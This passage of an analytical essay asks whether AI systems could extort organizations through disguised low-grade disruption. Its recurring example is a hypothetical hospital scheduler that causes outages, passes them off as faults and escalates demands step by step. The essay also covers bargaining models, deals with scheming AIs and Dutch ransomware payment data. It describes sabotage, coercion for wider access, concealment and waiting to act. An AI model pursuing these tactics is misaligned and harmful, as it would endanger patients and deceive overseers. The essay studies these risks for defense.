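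An AI system would find it hard to make its demands understood while staying hidden. Staff who mistake the outages it causes for ordinary faults may lift the restrictions on it. Once they suspect sabotage, though, they may take each outage as a sign that the restrictions are blocking something the system wants, and keep them. The system could remove the ambiguity by stating its demand, but managers would then know which access to guard most closely.

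The system must also keep causing harm, and bear the consequences itself, for as long as the managers refuse to give in. Every outage gives engineers another set of logs to compare, and managers who can do without the scheduler can end the campaign by removing it.

If managers lift restrictions on an AI system to end its outages, its promise to stop becomes less believable, because wider access gives it more ways to cause harm. Schelling discusses pressure that doesn't end automatically when the victim complies, which leaves the victim wondering what else the attacker will ask for. The system could reassure the managers by giving up its means of causing outages, but then nothing would stop them from reimposing the restrictions.

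Suspicion also gives managers more reason to refuse, since wider access looks much more dangerous once they believe the software is deliberately harming patients' care.

### Why many copies would struggle to promise

A promise from one copy of an AI system to stop causing outages gives little assurance if other copies can cause the same outages. Suppose 20 copies can each disrupt a hospital, and its managers think each copy has a 95% chance of keeping a promise to stop. If the copies act independently, the chance that all 20 keep their promises is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

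Copies of the same model may not act independently. If they all behaved identically, the chance would remain 95%, and one copy's good record would be evidence about the rest. But copies in different places have different instructions, tools and information, and a developer may replace them with a new version that behaves differently. If the copies pursue separate aims, each could gain by making one more demand, while all of them would share the loss of trust.

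Ordinary faults make this worse. If the scheduling system crashes a week after the hospital gives in, the managers may conclude that one of the copies has broken the promise, even if all 20 have kept it. An AI system that had caused outages and disguised them as accidents would find it especially hard to persuade anyone that the latest outage was a real accident.

### Whether harm would unite its targets

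If many copies of an AI system disrupted many organizations, their victims would also share a problem. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same scheduler and each loses $300,000 a year to outages. No hospital would spend $1 million on a full technical investigation by itself, but together they lose $12 million a year, so they could justify splitting the bill. They could also compare records and notice a pattern that no single hospital could see.

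Each hospital might still wait for another to pay for an investigation. A regulator or the scheduler's vendor could instead investigate on behalf of them all, and would have more reason to do so as more hospitals were affected. Similarly, a state that is attacked can involve its allies, as Albania considered doing.

Harm can also divide people. The Israelis who became more willing to concede were those living near the attacks. If an AI system concentrated its outages on a few hospitals, their managers might plead for a compromise while everyone else saw no reason to get involved. The system would do better to keep the number of victims small, but this would also limit what it could gain.

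### Small demands on small targets

Someone who expects disruption to work can accept most of this evidence and reply that it concerns states, which have police, intelligence services and allies, while a small firm may have one overworked IT manager. The dataset of cyber incidents excludes criminal attacks, so it doesn't cover companies that pay ransoms. Abrahms also excluded campaigns that sought only money or the release of prisoners.

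Researchers also disagree about whether small gains count as success. The political scientist Robert Pape found that six of 11 suicide terrorism campaigns were associated with significant policy changes. Abrahms objected that Pape's successes included limited Israeli withdrawals and the release of a Hamas leader, which left the groups' main aims unmet. The objection is fair when a group wants a state. But gains of that size might be enough for an AI system whose goal was somewhat more access, and it could use them to get more.

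Individuals are easier to coerce than governments. Schelling noted that changing a person's mind may be enough to coerce them, but a government may not give in until power shifts from some officials to others, because the people who suffer most may have no authority to concede. In a hospital, though, an exhausted engineer may be able to lift a restriction at three in the morning without asking anyone.

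Small steps can also get around a firm refusal. Schelling describes a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then starts wading. No single step seems worth a fight, and soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight. Adults do the same when they test a commitment with a minor trespass and call it an accident if anyone objects. An AI system could ask for one database, then another, and blame a software fault whenever someone complained. Its victims need not feel that they had submitted, which might prevent much of the resistance that Schelling saw over Quemoy.

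Schelling warned that these tactics don't always work, and suggested that a defender who can't enforce every detail of a commitment might benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. A hospital could fully investigate one outage in five, picking them at random. An AI system that needed 12 outages to wear the managers down would then have about a 93% chance of facing at least one investigation.

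## The case that AI systems would trade or wait instead

Outages hurt the hospital without directly giving the AI system anything. People who doubt disruption is likely think a system capable of running such a campaign would usually do better by trading good work for access, or by causing no trouble until it was stronger.

### Why both sides might prefer a bargain

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain why most disputes end without fighting. When two sides want the same prize, fighting gives each some chance of winning all of it but also harms both, so there is usually a way to divide the prize that both would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people and whose goals conflict with human goals.

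Suppose, using invented numbers, that people and an AI system both want something worth 100. The system has a 2% chance of winning a fight over it, and fighting would do 10 in damage to people and 1 to the system, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 to the system and 98 − 10 = 88 to people. People would do better to give up anything less than 12 than to fight, so both sides would prefer a deal that gives the system between 1 and 12.

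| Case | AI's chance of winning | Cost to AI | Cost to people | Value of fighting to AI | Most that people would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Conflict costs the AI more | 2% | 3 | 10 | −1 | 12 |
| AI cannot win | 0% | 1 | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| People have hardened their systems | 2% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the starting example, only 2 of the 12 points come from the AI system's chance of victory, and the other 10 come from the harm conflict would do to people. This supports the view that disruption works, because people would concede almost as much to a system that had no chance of taking over. But such a system would be worse off if it fought, and people who knew this would not believe its threat unless it had some further reason to carry it out, such as building a reputation that would help it later.

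Goldstein's own version treats the losses from war as a single share of the prize that fighting destroys. An AI system with a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the prize can expect to get 40% of the original prize. The expected value of fighting therefore never falls below zero, so empty threats cannot arise. This matters much more when one side has almost no chance of winning than when the sides are evenly matched.

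Goldstein thinks AI systems and people might still fight, because they might disagree about who would win. If the AI system in the example put its chances at 20%, it would demand at least 19, while people would still offer no more than 12. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no record of past conflicts. In the hospital, the managers might wrongly believe that staff could cope on paper for a week. They would learn otherwise after a few outages, so an AI system might briefly use disruption to show what it could do, and then bargain.

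People may also doubt that a bargain would last. If they expect the system's chance of winning to rise from 2% to 30% within a year, they know it could then demand at least 29, whatever it had agreed to earlier, so they might prefer to act against it now. Some concessions themselves raise the system's chance of winning. Goldstein's examples are letting an AI system improve itself and removing its off-switch. Wider access to a hospital's network is a milder case, and money would be safer to trade than any of these.

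The model also fails for AI systems dramatically stronger than people, as Goldstein accepts in the paper. One commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a forum post introducing the paper, objected that a vastly superior AI would be less like a rival than a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. This limit matters less here, since a system that strong would have little need for low-grade disruption.

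### When a powerful AI would trade instead of stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson asks what would restrain a very powerful AI that cares nothing for people but needs something they own. Thompson's example is an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips. It gains most by stealing the zinc unpunished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished, so it will buy the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. People will do so only if the theft would hurt them more than carrying out the punishment would.

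An AI system has a reason to keep each harm small if managers judge each one separately. Suppose replacing a hospital's AI scheduler would cost $900,000. No manager would replace it over a single $50,000 outage. But at 12 outages a year, replacing it would pay for itself in 18 months, so managers can credibly threaten to replace it only if they add up the outages.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but that people can move to the territory of a rival AI. Taking everything now would drive them away, so the AI might take less and keep them. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything at once, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period if it restrains itself. If *δ* is how much it values a gain one period from now compared with the same gain today, it restrains itself when

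*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, *δ* must be at least two-thirds. The same condition applies when people cannot leave, because people produce less after losing everything. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to meet it.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, leaving little to steal, until the AI pays them in advance. Full-scale theft therefore happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

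The model offers less support for peaceful trade than this suggests. When people cannot punish a patient AI, it takes 40 in every period and gives nothing back, which Thompson counts as a kind of theft. This is the outcome that people worried about lasting leverage fear. The hospital is closer to the first version, since its managers can still remove the scheduler, and the argument for trade is much stronger there.

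### Offering deals to misaligned AI systems

Some researchers want to make trade with AI systems possible before any system is strong enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) focuses on AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests. In return, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes it had found. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could better check whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

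An AI system would have good reason to doubt such an offer, because its developer controls most of what it sees and may be testing it with a fake deal. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, and two collaborators have proposed that AI companies adopt formal honesty policies, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* Companies would attach a credible "honest" label to genuine offers and compensate AI systems they had deceived in safety tests. The law could also help. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving AI systems basic private-law rights, including the rights to make contracts and hold property, so that they have more to gain from cooperation, but add that such rights would not remove every cause of catastrophic conflict.

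A little evidence suggests that AI systems respond to offers. In an experiment described in Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took the deal over 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money made no more difference than offering the model a chance to take its objections to Fish, so the experiment is better evidence for listening to AI systems than for paying them.

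The price of a deal depends heavily on the AI system's attitude to risk. If it cares equally about every extra unit of resources and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, using the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>

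where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and *u* is how much it values that wealth. Because *u* can never exceed 1, a 50% chance of owning everything is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is worth slightly more than that. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

An AI system with these preferences would pass up a gamble on taking over, but it might still cause low-grade disruption. Forethought warns that an overly cautious system would prefer a small, nearly certain theft to a larger but uncertain payment. In its example, the system can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the formula above it cooperates, but if it were a little over seven times as risk-averse it would steal. A scheduler would face much the same choice if it could gain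 a bit more access by causing outages that nobody was likely to trace. People therefore have to make small offences risky as well as making takeover unattractive.

### Hiding and waiting for a better opportunity

An AI system that expects to become more powerful has a different reason to avoid disruption. Every outage it causes might expose it, and it could then lose everything it hoped to gain later. Redwood Research illustrates this with a fictional system called CoCo-Q, which finds several security holes in its data centre but no opportunity worth the risk of discovery. Most of the time it does what people ask. It does sabotage some safety research, but to avoid detection, and pressuring people would defeat that purpose.

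Suppose an outage would win an AI system access worth 1 but carries a 10% chance of discovery, which would rule out a later opportunity worth 100. If the system thinks it has a 20% chance of still being around to use that opportunity, waiting is worth 20. The outage would reduce that by a tenth, so the system would give up 2 to gain 1 and should wait. If its chance of lasting that long were only 2%, it would give up just 0.2 and should go ahead. The break-even point is a 10% chance of lasting that long.

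Waiting may well not be worthwhile for AI systems. A commenter on *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* argued that developers could easily make each new model's goals differ from the last one's. A system that knew this would have little reason to lie low for the sake of its successors and would act while it could, probably clumsily enough to warn everyone. Redwood Research agrees that early systems should expect more capable ones to replace them, and suggests that developers could vary training so that successive systems are less likely to share goals. That would make waiting less attractive and could encourage disruption.

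Redwood Research thinks a system in this position should prefer a deal, but that depends on someone offering it a deal it trusts. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Nobody has offered the hospital's scheduler a deal, and it has little to gain by waiting if its vendor replaces it every six months.

Waiting also requires planning. If training had only reinforced a habit of failing whenever restrictions were on, as in unplanned versions of implicit extortion, the system would not hold back for a better opportunity. Years without disruption would therefore be evidence against systems of that kind, but much weaker evidence against systems that plan and wait.

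### Whether readiness to deal rewards threats

Paying AI systems to behave well could give them a reason to behave badly first. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, draws the same distinction as Christiano did between extortion, where the payment is to avoid harm, and trade, where it is for help. The danger comes from the first. Many proposed deals combine the two. Redwood Research's list includes reporting a security hole, which is help, but also ending sabotage and not trying to take over the developer. Even payment for help can go wrong if the AI system can create the need for it. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might give a system a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. A scheduler rewarded for every fault it reported would have a similar reason to create faults.

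Forethought's daily wage is partly a payment to avoid harm, since it is meant partly to discourage rebellion. But the developer would offer it before any threat and stop paying a system it caught misbehaving. A system would gain nothing by threatening as long as threats never raised the wage. If the hospital doubled its scheduler's wage after a bad month of outages, it would in effect be paying extortion.

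Refusing every threat would avoid this problem, but it can lead to great harm when the other side carries out its threats. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post by Mikhail Samin on the forum LessWrong, describes a compromise from a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two people have $10 to divide. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who thinks $5 is fair but is offered $4 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so on average gets slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would have brought. The other person still gets $4 most of the time.

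The hospital could apply the same idea to outages. Let *v* be what the AI system gains if the managers give in and *c* what it loses if they refuse. The campaign does not pay if the chance that they give in is below

*c* / (*v* + *c*)

If access is worth $100,000 to the system and a failed campaign costs it $20,000, the managers can give in up to about 17% of the time without making outages profitable. If failure would lead to its replacement, costing it $300,000, they can give in almost 75% of the time. A hospital that is good at catching sabotage can therefore give in more often without making sabotage worthwhile.

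Repetition makes the rule harder to follow. If the managers had a 16% chance of giving in after each outage, they would give in at least once over five outages about 58% of the time, so they would have to set one chance for the whole campaign. A commenter on Samin's post found a similar weakness in the $10 game. Someone who first proposes to keep $9, then offers an even split if refused, gets about $7 on average. Samin suggested rejecting all opening offers from such people and applying the rule only to their final one. The managers would also have to know roughly what access is worth to the AI system, and Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. Another reader asked how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives, which would be a serious problem for a hospital.

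A deeper objection is that the rule discourages threats only if the threatener adjusts to the victim's policy, and the threatener could instead commit first and leave the victim to adjust. One commenter pointed out that the two sides face much the same decision, and that cooperation among victims might work against threats while other factors might favor them. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, which could give the AI system the advantage.

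To refuse threats, a victim also has to recognize them. A lender that warns it will repossess a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, and a borrower who ignored the warning on principle would lose the house. A commenter gave the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. Any driver would swerve, so someone making a threat has a reason to make it look like an accident. Samin replied that a driver should still refuse to swerve if somebody had sent the boulder because they expected drivers to swerve. Hospital managers could follow that advice only if they could tell sabotage from an ordinary fault.

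## Why organizations pay ransoms, and what insurance changes

Ransomware attackers leave a note, so their victims know someone is attacking them. The victims' decisions therefore show what makes organizations give in to a threat they have recognized. Most now refuse to pay, and those that do pay are often unable to recover by themselves.

### Whether to pay and how much to pay

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, combines police reports of attacks between January 2019 and January 2023 with the files of an incident response firm, which helps victims investigate and recover from attacks. Excluding duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals left 481 attacks on organizations, and the paper uses 430 of these to describe who paid. About 28% of the victims did. The average payment was €431,000 but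 the median was €35,000, so the smaller half of the payments made up at most about 4% of the money.

Since most victims paid nothing, a single model of ransom sizes would confuse refusing to pay with paying very little. Meurs and colleagues instead used a hurdle model, which estimates the chance that a victim pays anything and then, separately, how much the payers pay. What criminals can expect from an attack is

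chance of payment × average amount when the victim pays

The two steps come from Connolly and Borrion's earlier interviews with 41 British victims, who seemed to ask first whether they could afford the ransom, and then whether paying was better than their other ways of recovering. Eight paid, mainly to avoid bankruptcy.

These are the Dutch figures before any adjustment for other differences between victims:

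| Victims | Share that paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 27% | €51,000 |
| Backups that could not restore the data | 58% | €361,000 |
| Backups that restored some of the data | 28% | €488,000 |
| Backups that restored all of the data | 11% | €1,513,000 |
| Confirmed data theft | 40% | €1,231,000 |
| No confirmed data theft | 25% | €89,000 |
| Insured against ransomware | 44% | €708,000 |
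| Not insured against ransomware | 24% | €133,000 |

### What backups change

Working backups made a large difference to whether victims paid, and the difference grew once Meurs and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* reported that victims with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay than those without, but 27.4 is an odds ratio. The odds of payment are the chance that a victim pays divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a victim without backups had a 50% chance of paying, its odds would be 1. Dividing those odds by 27.4 gives a chance of about 3.5%, which is about 14 times lower. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error means the true ratio could plausibly be from about 8 to 90, though even 8 would be a large effect.

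Victims whose backups failed paid about twice as often as victims who had none. After adjusting for other factors, this difference could be due to chance, but Meurs and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that organizations with valuable data are more likely to keep backups and so would have the most to lose when those backups fail. Attackers look for backups and delete them, and many companies underestimate how long it takes to restore their systems even from good copies.

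Just over half of the response firm's clients paid, compared with 21% of victims who went only to the police. Victims are more likely to hire a response firm when the damage is serious and recovery looks difficult, and a firm that knows how to arrange a payment makes paying easier. The difference therefore doesn't mean that responders talk victims into paying.

### Why data theft raises the price

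Victims paid after 40% of attacks with confirmed data theft and 25% of the others, but this difference doesn't show that theft made them more likely to pay. The Record's *Who pays, and why* at first reported that it did, but was later corrected. The researchers often confirmed theft through detailed analysis of network logs, the sort of work response firms do, and those firms' clients were already more likely to pay. Once the model accounted for such differences, the effect of theft on the decision was small enough to be chance.

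The Dutch data do not show whether theft persuades more victims to pay. The model estimates that theft multiplies the odds of payment by 1.3, but the margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 3. The raw percentages imply a doubling of the odds, which is well within that range.

Data theft has a much clearer effect on how much victims pay than on whether they pay. Among victims who paid, ransoms were 4.4 times as large when data was stolen, after adjusting for other factors. The paper's abstract gives 5.5 times, which does not match the estimates in the paper itself. Without adjustment, multiplying the share of victims who paid by the average payment gives criminals about €490,000 per attack with theft and €22,000 without it. Nearly all of that difference comes from larger payments. Criminals would therefore have good reason to steal data even if it did not persuade more victims to pay, although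 some of the gap probably arises because they steal from richer companies.

Victims can also end up paying more when an attack harms other people. Dutch IT companies paid an average of €268,000 per attack, including those that paid nothing, compared with about €95,000 in health care. Meurs and colleagues think this is because when an IT company stops working, its clients do too. Attackers may now contact a victim's clients first, with a sample of the stolen data, so that the clients press the victim to pay, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) from Veeam, Coveware's parent company.

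### Why victims pay high demands more often than low ones

Meurs and colleagues tried to measure how quickly the share of victims who pay falls as the ransom rises. They assumed that everyone who paid had paid the most they were willing to, and that everyone who refused would have paid slightly less than the last demand. On these assumptions, about 35% of victims would pay €100,000. This estimate looks too high, given that only 28% paid anything.

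*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found what looks like the opposite pattern. Victims paid more often when attackers opened with a high demand and then reduced it than when attackers set a low, fixed price. Payment was especially rare when the fixed price was below €10,000. The study combined the 481 Dutch attacks with 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups, and divided each case into six stages: the attackers' willingness to negotiate, the victim's response, whether a discount was offered, its size, whether the victim paid, and what happened afterwards.

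Larger ransoms appear to be paid more often mostly because of selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers demand a fixed €5,000 from each of 100 small firms, and 10 pay. They also demand €1 million from each of 100 large firms. Sixty of these restore their own systems and never reply, 40 negotiate, and 24 of those 40 pay €500,000. The payment rate is then 60% among the firms that negotiated and 10% among the small firms. The large firms that reached the end of a negotiation had the money and couldn't recover without the attackers. Asking the small firms for more money would not have made any of them more willing to pay.

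Meurs and colleagues also suggest that victims may come to see a large discount as a good deal, but the transcripts give this idea little support. Higher opening demands went with less payment, and the size of the discount made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the number of messages exchanged.

### What happens during the talks

Organizations with higher revenue were more likely to start negotiating and received smaller discounts, but were not clearly more likely to pay. Victims with fully working backups were less likely to reply. Attackers were also less likely to offer these victims a discount, apparently because most of them left. The researchers had expected them to use their strong position to bargain for larger discounts.

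Victims who had help from a response firm were far more likely to negotiate and more likely to get a discount, but the discount was no larger, and the firms had no detectable effect on the final decision on whether to pay. Responders seem to bring victims into negotiations, and few victims pay without negotiating, which helps explain why the response firm's clients in the first study paid so often.

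In the Dutch cases, victims were less likely to pay the more days the talks lasted, but in the transcripts, they were more likely to pay the more messages they exchanged. Nobody paid in the 43 negotiations with ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid in those with more than 50. When talks last many days with few messages, the victim may be stalling or restoring its systems. Many messages mean that both sides are still interested. They may also result from the decision to pay, since the victim then has to test sample files, arrange the transfer and get the key to work.

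The transcripts are also evidence against Hernandez-Castro and colleagues' view that attackers do best by refusing to bargain. The LockBit group came closest to refusing, with an average discount of 8% over 45 negotiations, and only 7% of its victims paid. Three other large groups, Akira, Conti and REvil, gave average discounts of 22% to 41%, and around a third of their victims paid. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups may have attacked different sorts of victims and only some transcripts reached a public website.

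Small organizations have had some protection because negotiating takes time, and it's hardly worth haggling for a week with a firm that can pay only €3,000. Low-cost attacks do seem to work on mid-sized companies. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the Akira group carrying out many of them, usually with lower demands, and getting paid more often than average. Those demands were low only by ransomware standards, since the median opening demand in the Akira transcripts was $390,000. If AI agents take over more of the work, much smaller victims could become worth attacking. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports that the security company GuidePoint already expects more frequent losses at organizations once too small to justify a human attacker's time.

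### How many victims pay now

Veeam's figures show that the share of Coveware's clients that paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. When attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything, only 15% paid. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, within their usual variation, and that nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment. Hinton gives a similar rate for GuidePoint's negotiation clients: just under 21% paid in the third quarter (about six of 29), compared with 50% a year earlier (nine of 18). With so few cases, a few different decisions would change that comparison a lot.

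Other sources give higher rates because they count different victims. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports Chainalysis's payment rates as 78.9% in 2022, 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Coveware's quarterly rates averaged about 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. Both Chainalysis and Coveware found that fewer victims are paying, but Chainalysis's rate fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025 probably partly because of how it counts.

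Coveware thinks victims refuse to pay mainly because they get so little for their money. If a company can restore its own systems, the attackers can offer only a promise to delete the stolen data, and nobody can check whether they keep it. Paying seldom frees the company from having to tell regulators and customers about the theft. The payment itself may not stay secret either. Someone leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which included the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet. Coveware describes first-time victims as so intent on avoiding the immediate loss that they underestimate the chance of a bad outcome after paying.

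Experience with mass thefts, in which criminals break into one widely used product and steal data from all its users at once, fits this explanation. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of victims paid in a 2021 campaign. Coveware knew of no victims who paid in a later campaign that affected several hundred organizations. Some had worked out for themselves what the thieves had taken, and in other cases the data was not very sensitive. Hinton gives a similar contrast from 2026. The group Clop stole mostly engineering files and named about 71 victims, and GuidePoint has confirmed no payments. The payments that GuidePoint could trace to ShinyHunters, another group that steals data without encrypting it, averaged about $600,000.

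Payment amounts vary much more than payment rates. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the average payment among Coveware's clients fell by 45% to about $1.03 million, while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. A few very large payments by law firms had raised the second-quarter average. According to Coveware, attackers demanded more from mid-sized companies in the third quarter, while large companies became less willing to pay millions when their systems were still running.

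Ransomware groups' total income has fallen less than the share of victims who pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis counted $820 million in payments for 2025, 8% less than the year before. That total may reach or exceed $900 million as the company identifies more payments, which would erase the decline. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the 2024 total grew in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. Fewer victims paid in 2025, but there were more attacks and the median payment rose to nearly $60,000.

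Ransomware groups have not attacked less as more victims have refused to pay. GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims on the groups' websites in the third quarter of 2026, 75% more than a year earlier. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar count of 2,830. Groups often remove victims who pay, so the lists would grow as fewer paid, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. But if the share of victims who paid fell from 23% to 20%, that alone would make the lists only about 4% longer, so most of the increase must have some other cause.

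The damage from an attack can also far exceed what the attackers gain. The Record puts the economic damage from the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis has so far counted for 2025.

### Does insurance make victims pay?

Insured victims in the Dutch data paid more often and in much larger amounts than uninsured victims. After adjustment, Meurs and colleagues found that insured victims' ransoms were 2.8 times as large, but found no evidence that these victims were more likely to pay. The six-stage study also found no link between insurance and the decision to pay.

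People usually suspect that insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. An insured company might spend less on security before an attack, and agree to a larger ransom after it because the insurer will pay. But Meurs and colleagues point out that moral hazard should also make insured victims more likely to pay at all, and they aren't. They suggest that ethical objections to paying, or policies that cover only part of the ransom, might explain this.

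The six-stage study has what seems a better answer, which is that insurers also cover income lost during an outage. Let *R* be the ransom and *L* what the victim loses if it refuses. If the insurer covers a share *a* of the ransom and a share *b* of the other losses, a victim that cares only about cost pays when

(1 − *a*) × *R* < (1 − *b*) × *L*

If a ransom is $400,000 and refusing would cost $300,000, an uninsured victim refuses. If an insurer covers 80% of the ransom and nothing else, the victim pays, because its share of the ransom is $80,000 and refusing would still cost it $300,000. But if the insurer covers 80% of both, refusing costs the victim only $60,000, so it refuses again. Insurance that covers both equally doesn't change which option is cheaper, but it lets the victim afford a larger bill either way. A firm with $100,000 in the bank can't pay a $400,000 ransom on its own,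 even if refusing would cost more, but it can pay an $80,000 share.

Attackers may also charge insured victims more. They can look up a company's revenue in public databases and may find its insurance policy among its files. Attackers who know that a policy covers $1 million have little reason to settle for $200,000. Meurs and colleagues found that insured victims got smaller discounts, even after allowing for the opening demand. This could be because attackers knew about the cover or because insured victims haggled less. To separate the two, researchers would need to know which attackers had seen the policy. Meurs and colleagues add that organizations that depend heavily on computers may be more likely to buy insurance, and they would have more to lose in an attack anyway. The figure of 2.8 therefore doesn't measure how much insurance by itself adds to a ransom.

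The finding on frequency may understate insurance's effect on whether victims pay. Insurers often get victims to hire a response firm, and victims who hired one were much more likely to pay. Both Dutch analyses compare insured and uninsured victims with the same level of help from responders. If insurance leads to payment partly by bringing in responders, this comparison leaves out that part of its effect. Earlier work by Cartwright and colleagues, which the six-stage study cites, found that insurance can make payment more likely in some settings, mainly because it gives victims the cash.

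Insurers could also hold ransoms down. They have seen many attacks and may know when a company can recover without paying, or how to negotiate a lower price. But Meurs and colleagues doubt that insurers have enough reason to do so, since paying is often the cheapest option in the short term. The six-stage study proposes that insurers cover a larger share of lost income than of the ransom, or make victims pay more of the ransom. If an insurer covered 80% of other losses but only 50% of the ransom, a victim would pay only when the ransom was less than 40% of what refusing would cost. That would discourage payment without ruining a company that could not recover any other way.

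### When the demand is for access

An insurer can reimburse a ransom, but it can't give an AI system access to a hospital's network. It can cover the cost of outages, though, which could make the hospital less willing to concede. In the earlier example of a hospital with 12 outages a year, conceding was the cheapest choice, but it might not be if an insurer paid 80% of the outage costs.

| Choice | Direct cost | Hospital's share of outage costs | Hospital's total | Insurer's share |
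|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endure | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| Concede | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $80,000 |
| Harden | $250,000 | $30,000 | $280,000 | $120,000 |

Enduring the outages is now the cheapest choice for the hospital, and the AI system gets nothing. The insurer probably wouldn't accept this for long. It would save $400,000 a year if the hospital conceded wider access and $360,000 if the hospital hardened its systems. Since the hospital bears the security risk of wider access, an insurer considering only this customer would prefer the concession.

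An insurer that covered many hospitals might instead prefer hardening to conceding. In an earlier example, one hospital's concession led to three more outages elsewhere, costing $150,000. If the same insurer had to pay 80% of that, conceding would save it only $280,000, less than hardening would save. It would then have a financial reason to care about harm that the first hospital could ignore. It could pay for the hardening itself and still save $110,000 in the first year.

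Low-grade disruption may also be too minor for insurance to matter. If the hospital had to pay the first $50,000 of each claim, the insurer would pay nothing for $50,000 outages, however many there were. The insurer would also pay nothing if the policy excluded losses caused by AI software. In either case, the managers would face the original costs, and conceding would again be cheapest.

When an AI system demands access instead of money, the victim also doesn't have to ask whether it can afford to pay, which was the British victims' first question. Even a hospital with no money can lift a restriction. Poor organizations, which ransomware groups have little reason to spend time on, might therefore be the easiest for an AI system to wear down.

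Such a system might also set its demands more accurately than any criminal could. Ransomware groups have to guess what a victim will pay, so they look up its revenue and search for its insurance policies. An AI scheduler that handles thousands of appointments already has much of the information needed to work out which outages do the most harm, and it could learn from each refusal.

The fall in ransom payments may be a poor guide to how managers would respond to demands like this. Many victims now refuse because they would be paying for a promise they can't check. If scheduling recovers as soon as the IT department lifts the restrictions, the managers can see at once that conceding has worked, at least for now. They are more like victims buying a decryption key, and the Dutch figures suggest that such victims refuse mainly when they can recover without one. For the hospital, recovering without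 the AI's cooperation would mean running its operating theatres without the scheduler. Written instructions for working on paper would not be enough if nobody had tried them, just as backups did little for the Dutch victims who found that they couldn't restore their data.

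## Whether paying stops the attacks

An attacker gains lasting leverage only if the victim keeps conceding, so it matters whether the attacks continue after the first payment. *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026) reports that the Australian government tells victims that paying can increase their chances of another attack. Security companies' surveys seem to support this, since most of the payers they ask report being attacked again. However, Dutch police records suggest that most attackers leave once they are paid.

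### What happened to Dutch victims who paid

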